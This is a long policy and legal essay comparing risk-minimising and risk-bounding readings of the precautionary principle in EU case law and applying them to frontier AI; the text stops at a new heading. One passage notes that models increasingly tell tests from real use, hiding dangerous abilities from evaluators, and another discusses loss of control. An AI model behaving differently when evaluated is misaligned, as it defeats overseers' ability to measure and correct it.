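# The precautionary principle and frontier AI: reducing risk as far as possible or keeping it below an accepted limit

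## Precaution, frontier AI and two targets for risk

In law and policy, the precautionary principle allows authorities to take protective measures against a possible serious harm while scientists are still unsure how likely that harm is. It began in German environmental law, spread through international treaties in the 1980s and 1990s, and is now part of European Union law, where it also applies to food, medicines and chemicals. Some scholars propose applying it to artificial intelligence.

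The precautionary principle lets authorities act early, but it does not define how much risk reduction is enough. They could require that risk be reduced as far as possible, or that it be kept below a level society has accepted. These two standards often lead to the same safeguards, but an activity can meet one and fail the other. For the most capable AI models, the choice of standard can determine whether a developer may release a model at all.

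### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT, learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, including writing text, programming and answering scientific questions. Because the most capable models change over time, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Its definition also includes agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

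Three large-scale harms dominate the discussion, and the first is help with biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This is a clear case of precaution, since the developers acted although nobody had shown that the models would give such help.

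The second fear is cyberattack, for which the evidence is firmer. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The remaining fear is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference found that the conditions that could trigger such catastrophes were still poorly understood.

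Better testing alone does not remove the uncertainty, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a dangerous ability can go unnoticed in an evaluation. Bengio and colleagues say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Environmental regulators faced the same dilemma decades earlier, and the precautionary principle grew out of their attempts to deal with it.

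### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a frontier model is safe enough, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. For example, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible is a hazard. The risk depends on how likely somebody is to use it for an attack, whether the attack would succeed and how many people would die.

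The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an event that kills 10,000 people gives an average of ten deaths a year, the same as an activity that reliably kills ten people every year. Many people would not regard the two as equally acceptable, so a rule about risk may need to include probability and severity separately as well as their product.

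Often no one can multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, because at least one of them is unknown. Bourguignon (2015), in *The precautionary principle*, a study for the European Parliament, distinguishes uncertainty, where the kind of harm is known but its probability is not, from ignorance, where even the possible harms are unknown. When both the harm and its probability are known, lawyers speak of prevention rather than precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* makes nearly the same distinctions for decision theory, but decision theorists use the word "risk" only when the probabilities are known, while engineers and regulators use it in all of these cases.

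Under this scheme, a terrorist's use of a model to make a biological weapon falls under uncertainty, because the outcome is easy to describe but experts cannot agree on its probability. Loss of control is closer to ignorance, because there is no settled list of the ways it could happen.

Risk managers call the risk before any safeguards "inherent risk" and the risk that remains afterwards "residual risk" (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). If a filter blocks nine in ten dangerous requests to a model, the risk from the tenth is residual. Nearly every safeguard leaves some residual risk, and the dispute about how far precaution must go is about how much may remain.

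### From German clean-air law to Wingspread

The German term for the precautionary principle is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which also translates as "foresight principle". Bourguignon traces it to the preparation of air-pollution legislation in the 1970s; Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, also traces it to the clean-air laws of the 1960s. The Federal Immission Control Act of 15 March 1974 applies the idea. Its purpose clause, reproduced in the Umweltbundesamt's *Federal Immissions Control Act*, aims to protect people, animals, plants, soil, water and air from harmful effects and to prevent such effects from arising.

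The second aim was the new one. German law already had a principle of danger prevention, under which the state must step in once damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution allows the state to act sooner. The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, writes in *Precautionary principle* (2021) that plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough, even if the state is not convinced that the risk is real.

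German officials promoted the idea of precaution abroad through the North Sea conferences. In 1987 ministers at the conference accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they went further and promised to act against certain persistent, toxic substances even where no scientific evidence proved a link between emissions and effects.

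The best-known formulation followed in June 1992, when governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, according to their capabilities. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used ..." to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

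Under that sentence, a state may not decline to act merely because the science is incomplete. It may still decline because the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible, or because the measure costs too much for what it achieves.

Campaigners and some scientists wanted more, and in January 1998, 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe agreed on a statement at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the full text. Under the statement, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if some causal links are not scientifically proven. The burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Those who apply the principle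 must also examine every alternative, including not going ahead.

The participants argued that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, leaving victims to prove afterwards what harmed them.

The Rio Declaration is the usual example of a weak precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify inaction. The Wingspread Statement is the usual example of a strong one, under which whoever wants to carry on an activity must first show that it is safe. There are also positions in between. Bourguignon describes a median reading, on which uncertainty justifies action before anyone has fully established cause and effect, and a maximal one, on which uncertainty makes regulation necessary until someone proves there is no hazard.

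Much of the disagreement over precaution comes from this range of readings. Critics who call the principle paralysing or unscientific mostly have the maximal reading in mind, while its defenders mostly argue for the minimal one. An argument that defeats one reading may not apply to the other. For example, critics can fairly object that the maximal reading could block any activity, because absolute certainty is unattainable. That objection does not apply to the Rio Declaration, which does not require certainty.

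### When to act, who must prove what, and how far to go

Formulations of the precautionary principle differ on separate matters, and a person can be strict on one and lenient on another. The labels "weak" and "strong" obscure this because they suggest a single scale.

Every version of the precautionary principle sets conditions for how severe a possible harm must be, and how much evidence of it there must be, to justify action under uncertainty. The Rio Declaration requires a threat of serious or irreversible harm, while the Wingspread Statement requires only a threat of harm to health or the environment. The evidence required varies at least as much. Bourguignon reproduces a scale that places the Rio Declaration near the end where harm is almost proven and the 1990 North Sea declaration near the end where evidence has only begun to accumulate. Frontier AI easily meets the severity condition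 because the feared harms include mass death. The dispute is about whether the evidence amounts to more than speculation.

The governments at Rio set no rule on who bears the burden of proof, while the Wingspread participants put it on the proponent. German practice takes a middle course, in which the authority must first point to plausible indications of harm and the operator must then refute them. According to Bourguignon, most commentators regard a reversed burden of proof as a possible consequence of the principle rather than part of its core, a view the European Commission shared in its Communication of 2000.

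People debating AI sometimes treat reversing the burden of proof as the whole of the precautionary principle. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, presents the principle as a shift of that burden to those who promote a technology, and contrasts it with managing harms after adoption. This is the strong version of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration's version, a government can take precautions against an AI model while carrying the burden of proof itself.

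A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof. The Wingspread statement is less definite here than its reputation suggests, because it never specifies what the proponent has to prove. In the accompanying announcement, the network wrote that those responsible must vouch for an activity's "harmlessness". Taken literally, that would rule out cars and most medicines. If the word means something milder, a developer who accepts the burden still has to decide whether to show that every possible safeguard is in place or that the remaining risk is small.

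The precautionary principle does not specify how far risk must be reduced. The Umweltbundesamt leaves the choice of response to legislators, within the bounds of proportionality, and the responses it lists range from gathering information to prohibiting an activity. Bourguignon notes that many writers think even the strictest interpretation of the principle does not prescribe a particular measure. Commentators complained that the Commission's Communication also left the acceptable level of risk unresolved.

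Rio's phrase "cost-effective measures" does not settle how far to reduce risk. To economists, a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given target. In Bourguignon's list of steps for a cost-effectiveness analysis, policymakers first set an acceptable level of risk, and the analysis includes no method for choosing that level.

The claim that one may act under uncertainty does not imply that one must keep reducing risk until no further reduction is possible. Some supporters of precaution nevertheless believe that it rules out accepted limits. The Center for Health, Environment and Justice, a campaign group quoted in A Small Dose of Toxicology's *The Precautionary Principle*, describes precaution as a move away from asking "what level of harm is acceptable?" and towards asking "how can we prevent harm?". Rejecting accepted limits is coherent and may even be right for some harms,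 but it needs a separate argument.

### Minimising and bounding

Minimising requires reducing risk as far as possible, whatever its current level. Bounding requires showing that risk is below a stated limit, and stopping the activity if it is not.

Car brakes illustrate the difference between bounding and minimising risk. Under a bounding rule, an inspector measures the braking force and compares it with a legal minimum. A car that passes is allowed on the road even if its owner could easily afford better brakes, and a car that fails is not, however much its owner has spent on it. Under a minimising rule, the inspector asks whether the owner could still improve the brakes. The owner of a car with good brakes may then have to improve them further, while the owner of an old car with poor brakes may drive it if nobody makes better parts, because that owner has done everything possible.

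The second half of that example depends on what "possible" covers, because leaving the car in the garage is also possible and removes the risk entirely. Taken strictly, minimising would therefore ban anything dangerous, and regulators who use the rule nearly always soften it. The common British form is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires people to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Bounding is also an established approach. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

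Suppose the product is a frontier model instead of a car, and its developer has removed dangerous material from the training data, trained the model to refuse certain requests and set up monitoring for misuse. Under the minimising approach, the regulator asks whether any further safeguard is available. If there is none, the developer has complied, even though nobody knows how large the residual risk is.

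Under bounding, the developer has to estimate the residual risk and compare it with the limit. The model stays off the market if the estimate is above the limit or if there is no credible estimate, because the rule requires someone to show that the risk is low enough.

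## How EU law uses the precautionary principle

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two main treaties, mentions the precautionary principle once, without defining it. Under Article 191(2), EU environmental policy must aim at a high level of protection and follow the precautionary principle, along with the principles of preventing damage, rectifying it at source and making the polluter pay. Under Article 191(3), the institutions must also take account of the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting or not acting.

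Article 7 of the General Food Law, a 2002 regulation, defines the precautionary principle, but only for food and animal feed. When an assessment finds a possible harm to health and scientific uncertainty persists, authorities may take provisional measures "necessary to ensure the high level of health protection chosen" in the EU, until they have the information for a full assessment. The level of protection is how much safety the political authorities have already decided to secure, and it determines how much risk is acceptable.

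The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the fullest official account of how EU law uses the principle. In it, the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains when it will apply the principle and what conditions it will meet when it does.

### Whether to act and how to act

The Commission separates the decision to act from the choice of measure. It calls the decision to act political, but someone must first identify potentially harmful effects of a phenomenon, product or process. Scientists must then evaluate the evidence as completely as they can and still find the risk too uncertain to determine.

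The evaluation follows the usual steps of toxicology: identifying the hazard, working out how the harm varies with the dose, estimating people's exposure, and combining these to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Commission wants every step attempted before anyone acts. If nobody can prove cause and effect or put a number on the probability, that does not justify inaction. The views of a credible minority of scientists also count.

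The precautionary principle applies only when there are reasonable grounds for concern that the effects "may be inconsistent with the high level of protection" chosen for the EU. Uncertainty alone is not enough. To apply this test, an authority needs some idea of the level of protection it wants. Even when the test is met, the European Commission treats a decision to do nothing as a legitimate response.

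An authority that acts can choose from a wide range of measures, from funding research or informing the public to a total ban. Its choice must meet the same conditions as any other risk measure. One is proportionality, which the Commission judges against the chosen level of protection. The measure must be able to achieve that level, but the authority should consider a less restrictive measure if it would do so equally well. A ban may be excessive for one potential risk but the only possible response to another, especially when the assessment is so incomplete that few other options remain. Measures should also resemble those already in force in comparable fields where the science is complete.

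The authority must also compare the short- and long-term consequences of action and inaction. The European Commission includes in this comparison an economic cost-benefit analysis where feasible, the effectiveness of each option and its acceptability to the public. It gives the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. The comparison does not determine what level of protection an authority should choose, because it has to show an overall advantage in "reducing risks to an acceptable level", which assumes that level has already been set.

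Precautionary measures are provisional but have no fixed expiry date. They stay in force as long as the data are incomplete and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. Authorities should keep research going so that they can review the measures. Under World Trade Organization rules on food safety and animal and plant health, a country that restricts imports on incomplete evidence must look for the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

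Who bears the burden of proof depends on the product. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, and the company has to do the scientific work to evaluate the risk. Until the risk to human health can be evaluated with sufficient certainty, the legislator may not authorise the substance, except for tests. For products that need no prior approval, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission was willing to shift that burden to producers case by case, but not as a general rule.

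### Zero risk and the "minimum acceptable level"

The European Commission states that precautionary measures "must not aim at zero risk, something which rarely exists". It also says that judging what risk is acceptable to society is "an eminently political responsibility". Together with the proportionality test, these statements come close to bounding. Politicians choose an acceptable level of risk, scientists estimate the risk as well as they can, and a measure is good enough once it brings the risk down to that level. An authority that then tightened its rules further would have to explain why a less restrictive measure was not enough.

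In the introduction, however, the Commission writes that decision-makers have to put measures in place to eliminate a risk "or at least reduce it to the minimum acceptable level". This phrase combines the idea of an accepted limit ("acceptable") with that of reducing risk as far as possible ("minimum"). Taken literally, it makes little sense. There can be a maximum acceptable risk but hardly a minimum one, because a society that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of death from a product also accepts a chance of one in ten million. The Commission may have meant the minimum acceptable level of protection, or the lowest risk that anyone can reach.

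The phrase probably should not be given much importance, because it comes from a passage about public fears and the guidelines refer simply to an acceptable level. However, as well as an acceptable level of risk, the Communication includes a rule for minimising risk. Among the cautious practices of risk assessors, it lists the use of ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") for certain toxic contaminants.

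### Antibiotics in animal feed

The EU courts had to decide what an acceptable level of risk means in a dispute over antibiotics that farmers added to feed in small amounts to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, where the ministers of the member states meet, withdrew the authorisation of four of these additives, including Pfizer's virginiamycin and Alpharma's bacitracin zinc. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. In 1999, when the companies failed to get the withdrawal suspended, the Court of Justice of the European Union reported that the consequences for public health could be very serious because medicines might stop working against certain bacteria. It was uncertain how far resistance spread in this way.

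Both companies asked the Court of First Instance, the lower EU court now called the General Court, to annul the withdrawal. It ruled against both on 11 September 2002. Pfizer had alleged errors in the risk assessment and misuse of the precautionary principle. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that the EU institutions did not have to wait for harm to occur or have conclusive evidence of the risk, because the principle applies precisely where such evidence is missing. But they could not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The available data had to back up the risk adequately, even if they did not prove it.

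The judges then held that the institutions must determine a "critical probability threshold" for harm to health and for the seriousness of that harm, above which they must take preventive measures despite the uncertainty. They may not base their decisions on zero risk. They must ensure a high level of health protection, but it does not have to be "the highest that is technically possible". This is the clearest rejection in the case law of the idea that precaution obliges the EU to minimise risk. A legislature may still choose a very strict level of protection.

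The threshold is flexible, however. The Court of First Instance allowed authorities to set it case by case, based on how severe, lasting and reversible the harm might be and how concrete the risk appears. They do not have to publish a number beforehand. An authority that decides what risk is acceptable when it already has the evidence is much less constrained than an inspector who must apply a legal minimum for car brakes.

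Judges also intervene only if an institution made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion, and they do not replace its assessment of complex facts with their own. This limited review makes procedure more important. For example, the Council could withdraw an additive without the opinion of the competent scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances and with other adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. The court also confirmed that it checks whether institutions follow their own published guidelines, which gives the Communication some legal effect although it is only guidance.

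### Slimming drugs and the priority of health

Two months later the same court, the Court of First Instance, gave the principle its broadest definition in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), which the drug companies won. The case concerned appetite suppressants related to amphetamine. In 1996 the Commission had allowed them to stay on the market with restrictions, despite a risk of primary pulmonary hypertension, a usually fatal lung condition. In March 2000 it ordered the member states to withdraw them. The risks had not changed, but the Commission's scientific advisers now judged the drugs by their long-term effect on weight and found them ineffective.

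The court described precaution as a general principle of EU law (then called Community law). It requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones. When it is scientifically uncertain whether a risk exists, the decision to use the principle generally depends on the level of protection the authority has chosen.

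The Court of First Instance did not treat the priority of health over profit as a duty to minimise risk, which would make any further reduction that costs only money compulsory. It required measures to be proportionate, and it held that the harm an authority may accept from a medicine depends on the medicine's benefits. A cancer drug, for example, may have side effects that would be unacceptable in a cough syrup. Because a medicine's benefits are also health benefits, giving priority to health does not automatically favour the lower risk. The court also cited the need to keep a range of treatments available as a reason to leave a drug on the market when there is no solid evidence against it.

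A company must show that its medicine is safe and effective before it gets an authorisation. While the authorisation is valid, the burden of proof is on the authority, but it needs only "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts, even if that evidence does not resolve the uncertainty. According to the court, this standard does not reverse the burden of proof.

The Court of First Instance nevertheless annulled the withdrawals because the Commission had no power to order them. It added that they would have failed even if the Commission had had that power, because no new data supported them. The advisers had used exactly the same evidence in 1999 as in 1996, and a change in expert opinion was not enough.

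### Challenges to lenient decisions

In the antibiotics and slimming-drug cases, companies complained that the authorities had been too strict. The principle works differently when somebody complains that they were too lenient, and such challenges seldom succeed. In 2007 Sweden, supported by Denmark, Austria and Finland, won a case to annul the Commission's approval of paraquat, one of the world's most widely used weedkillers. The Commission had approved it in December 2003, although 13 countries had banned it.

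The rules prohibited any exposure of workers above the "acceptable operator exposure level" set for the substance. The Court of First Instance (2007) pointed out that in a study from Guatemala, one worker's exposure had reached 118% of that level although the workers used paraquat under the proposed conditions. A French study advised against applying it with equipment carried on the back. The Commission's reports did not assess the literature on a possible link with Parkinson's disease, and they examined the effects on hares and on bird embryos in each case for only one of the 14 intended uses. The court annulled the approval. It applied much the same standard of proof as in the slimming-drug case, under which solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is a reason to refuse it.

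France had less success in a case about transmissible spongiform encephalopathies, a group of fatal brain diseases that includes "mad cow disease" in cattle and scrapie in sheep. EU rules had required farmers to cull whole herds. In June 2008 the Commission relaxed the rules for sheep and goats, because new data showed no epidemiological link between scrapie and mad cow disease, which can infect people, and because a new test could tell the two apart. France argued that scientists still did not know whether other animal forms of the disease could pass to humans or how reliable the test was. A judge considering interim measures found the French argument "not without substance", according to the order's text on the legal database Lexploria.

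The full court nevertheless upheld the relaxation in 2011. It examined the evidence in detail and repeatedly described the remaining risks as low, very low or extremely low. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed France's appeal in July 2013, as Agence Europe's *Encephalopathy decision goes against France* (2013) reported.

In *Blaise*, a French court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation itself violated the precautionary principle. The case arose after 21 activists entered shops in the French department of Ariège on 27 September 2016 and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. At their criminal trial, they relied on necessity and the precautionary principle. The French court questioned the regulation because companies test their own products and because it thought the rules neglected the combined effects of a product's ingredients.

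The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019) that the precautionary principle binds the EU legislature as well as the Commission. When the legislature writes rules for pesticides, it must ensure that the authorities get enough information to assess the risks to health. But the Court would intervene only for a manifest error, and it found none. The pesticide regulation requires an assessment of known combined effects, and the authorities must independently evaluate a company's tests. Any mistakes in the approval of glyphosate would be grounds for challenging that approval, but would not make the regulation invalid.

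The pesticide regulation also shows that a legislature can combine the two rules. It bounds risk by requiring workers' exposure to stay below a limit with a safety margin of at least 100. It also minimises risk by requiring makers to formulate the product so that exposure and other risks are as low as technically possible. A product that meets the limit may therefore still fail if its maker could have formulated it more safely.

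### Do the courts apply a threshold of their own?

On one reading in legal scholarship, EU judges apply a "quantitative threshold" when someone challenges a decision as too lenient. On this view, they assess the size of the uncertain risk by considering how dangerous the substance might be, how much exposure there is and how far scientists disagree. They annul the decision if the risk is so high that the authority can hardly have been pursuing a high level of protection. They leave politicians to decide whether the risk is worth running, because people disagree about that for moral and political reasons.

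There is a good argument for judicial restraint, because some uncertainty nearly always remains. If judges could overrule an authority whenever they found a risk unacceptable, any measure short of a ban would be open to challenge. The drawback is that courts don't decide whether the risk is acceptable, which is the question that matters most to the people who bring the cases.

The part about deference fits the cases well, but the part about the size of the risk is more convincing for the French case, where the low risk was decisive, than for paraquat. One worker's exposure to paraquat was 118% of the limit, and limits of this kind normally include a large safety margin, so the figure does not show that the danger was very high. The simpler explanation is that the rules prohibited any exposure above the limit and a study had found one, so the judges did not need a threshold of their own.

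In 2021 the Commission renewed the approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide. According to the environmental law group ClientEarth, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, had identified a high risk to aquatic organisms, to honeybees and to other insects and related animals outside the treated fields. The Commission relied on restrictions on use to reduce these risks. The campaign group PAN Europe sued and at first lost. In February 2024 the General Court held that the Commission, as the manager of the risk, could impose measures that reduce it to an acceptable level (summarised in Agence Europe's *EU General Court dismisses PAN Europe's action*).

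The Court of Justice reversed this on 18 December 2025. According to PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, the Commission had assumed a 99% reduction in spray drift without showing that farmers could achieve it, and nobody had examined the long-term toxicity of at least one product containing the substance. In its letter to the Commission, *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026), the group concludes that the Commission may depart from EFSA's critical concerns only with solid evidence that its restrictions will bring the substance within the legal criteria. PAN Europe won the case and has an interest in reading it broadly. Even on a narrower reading, the judges required evidence that the Commission's measures would achieve the level of acceptable risk already in the law, rather than choosing a new level themselves.

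A month earlier the General Court had ruled on pesticides whose approvals would expire before the authorities finished reassessing them. *Plant protection products* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the Commission may extend an approval temporarily, but not automatically or systematically. One of the extensions, for the fungicide dimoxystrobin, had added up to six years.

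The quantitative-threshold reading therefore needs a correction. EU judges leave the choice of acceptable risk to politicians, but once the legislature has written that choice into law, they have become quite demanding about the evidence that a product meets it. Their review is weakest where the law contains no definite criterion. A successful court challenge also does not guarantee a stricter outcome. After the cypermethrin judgment, the Commission opened a further administrative procedure instead of banning the substance, according to PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*.

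### Does the principle reach AI?

These cases all concern chemicals, medicines or animal disease. Article 191 covers environmental policy and Article 7 of the General Food Law covers food and feed, so neither applies directly to a language model that helps somebody design a virus. Any legal duty of precaution for AI has to come from the wider principle that the courts have developed.

The broadest support for applying the principle to AI is in the slimming-drug case, where the Court of First Instance wrote that the principle is meant to keep people's health, consumers and the environment well protected "in all the Community's spheres of activity". That wording would easily cover AI. But this was a lower court, and it did not need so broad a statement to decide the case, because the Commission's lack of power was already enough to invalidate the withdrawals.

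*Blaise* is narrower and carries more authority. The Court of Justice of the European Union held there that the principle also applies when the institutions adopt measures to protect human health under other policies, including the internal market. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is largely an internal-market law, and its stated purposes include a high level of protection of health and safety. The legislature's duty of precaution would therefore seem to apply to any rule in the Act meant to prevent mass casualties from a biological weapon. The argument also works for cyberattacks on hospitals or water supplies. It is much weaker for fraud, job losses or political manipulation, which threaten health less directly. Loss of control would count to the extent that people could die from it.

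A pesticide harms people by its own action, while a model causes a biological attack only if a criminal uses it. This difference is not a very strong objection to applying the precautionary principle to models, because the harm feared from virginiamycin was also indirect. It ran from the feed to bacteria in animals, then to bacteria in people, and finally to patients whose medicines no longer worked. The court asked whether human health was at risk, and the length of the causal chain did not stop the Council from acting. National security, however, remains the responsibility of the member states, which limits what the EU may regulate.

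The requirement of scientific support is a bigger obstacle. The AI developers who added safeguards in 2025 had only tests that could not rule out that their models might help with biological weapons. In the slimming-drug case, the Commission's advisers had written that they could not rule out a risk of the drugs damaging heart valves. The Court of First Instance took this to mean only that nobody could show there was no such risk, and the advisers had found no solid evidence of an increased risk. A regulator who restricted a model only because tests could not exclude a danger would have similarly weak scientific support.

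Test results showing that a model gives novices substantial help with the difficult steps would be much better evidence, even if nobody could say how likely an attack was. Where the data make a complete risk assessment impossible, *Alpharma* requires one that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. A regulator would have more trouble showing that concern about loss of control goes beyond conjecture, because even the ways it could happen are in dispute.

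If the principle applies, it will help a regulator who wants strict rules more than a citizen who finds the rules too lax. Judges will respect the regulator's choice of acceptable risk if it shows an adequate scientific basis and a proportionate measure, whereas the citizen has to show a manifest error. Sweden could compare a worker's exposure with a limit in the rules, but a court has no comparable benchmark for a frontier model unless the rules state a limit on its risk.

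The principle can also influence how judges read an unclear provision. In *Confédération Paysanne* (2018), the Court of Justice interpreted an exemption from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms. The exemption covered plants bred by mutagenesis, which changes an organism's genes without inserting foreign DNA, and the text did not distinguish between old and new techniques. The judges limited the exemption to techniques with a long safety record, because a recital of the directive mentioned such a record and a wider exemption would have conflicted with the precautionary principle. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also refers to precaution in a recital, but the code is voluntary and lacks the force of a directive.

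## Reducing risk as far as possible

A minimising rule requires people to take the available option that leaves the least risk. The rule sets no acceptable level of risk, so the result depends entirely on which options are available.

### Which options count

Suppose a developer could release a frontier model without safeguards, with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or with the filter and a team that reviews suspicious conversations. Using invented figures, suppose the yearly chance that somebody uses the model in a catastrophic attack is 1 in 100 without safeguards, 1 in 500 with the filter, and 1 in 1,000 with the filter and the reviewers. Reducing the risk as far as possible then requires both the filter and the reviewers.

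The developer could also remove the risk by keeping the model off the market. If this counts as an option, minimising risk amounts to a ban, even if safeguards would bring the risk down to one in a billion. If it does not count, the developer may release the model at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and could release it at 1 in 10 if no available safeguard did better. Either way, the size of the remaining risk does not affect whether the developer may release the model.

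The developer also has options between releasing a useful model and releasing nothing. It could make the model refuse all questions about viruses, about biology, or about science. Each broader refusal makes the model safer and less useful, and refusing every request would have the same effect as a ban. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, use the example of speed limits. Lower limits prevent accidents, but nobody wants a limit of 5 km per hour. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has to decide how useful the product must remain.

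British judges faced this problem in *Latimer v AEC* (1953), where a film of oil had made a factory floor slippery and the employer could have closed the works until the floor was safe. The judges decided that it did not have to, because the danger was only that somebody might fall. They would have decided differently if the danger had been fire, according to *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, an article from the trade union research institute ETUI-REHS. The employer therefore had to close the works only if the danger was serious enough.

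ETUI-REHS also criticises a 2006 judgment about two road workers who died when they moved a 9.1-metre lighting tower into power cables hanging at 7.5 metres. The judges accepted the employer's training and the instructions on the tower as enough. According to the institute, they never considered shorter towers or a different site layout. The employer had done everything possible if training and instructions were the only options, but clearly not if it could have used shorter towers.

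A developer has few ways left to reduce risk once it has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then run and alter, because it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. A rule requiring developers to reduce risk as far as possible would therefore demand very little if it applied only after publication. To have much effect, the rule has to apply while the developer can still choose how to release the model.

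### How far cost is an excuse

Legal duties to minimise risk differ mainly in how far they accept cost as a reason to stop. One of the strictest, which does not mention cost, is in the European Union's *Directive 2004/37/EC* (2004). The directive protects workers from substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction. Employers must replace such a substance with a safer one if this is technically possible. If it is not, they must use the substance in a closed system, and if that is also impossible, they must in most cases reduce exposure to "as low a level as is technically possible".

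Even this directive lets an employer who cannot replace the substance go on using it, rather than requiring the employer to give up the work. For frontier AI, the equivalent of replacement would be to use a weaker or more specialised model wherever it can do the job. That would limit the use of frontier models for routine work, but it would not stop a developer from building one for tasks that no weaker model can do.

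The European Union's medical device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The definition therefore takes account of benefits to patients, but it does not mention the manufacturer's costs. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current. Lowering its power would make it safer, but below a certain level it would no longer work, so the manufacturer does not have to go that far. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would have to pay for reviewers but would not have to block every question about viruses, because doing so would also stop vaccine researchers from using the model.

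There was a long dispute over whether manufacturers may consider cost when reducing risk. An international standard for medical devices had treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, which lets manufacturers consider cost. The European Commission objected in 2010, and a later European version of the standard required manufacturers to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the bodies that certify devices then reported that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

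In practice, manufacturers now show that they have reduced risk as far as possible by showing that they follow the state of the art. The European Union's regulation on diagnostic tests also refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in medicine. This standard gives manufacturers a point at which they can stop reducing risk, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino think the phrase means something close to good current practice in the industry, which can reduce risk much less than is possible.

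The principle of keeping radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) explicitly takes economic and social factors into account. "Reasonably" leaves a lot of room for judgement, and ALARA by itself does not specify how much weight to give safety against money.

The ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") standard comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a measure only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The wording appears in guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE also quotes a judge's remark that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

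Both EU laws require more than minimising risk. Under the carcinogens directive, exposure must also stay below a limit value for each listed substance, whatever is technically possible. Under the medical device regulation, the residual risk must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. Some devices, such as coloured contact lenses, have no medical benefit, so their risk must not exceed "the maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. The legislature seems to have recognised that a manufacturer could do everything possible to reduce a product's risk and still have a product that is too dangerous.

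### Does "reasonably practicable" satisfy EU law?

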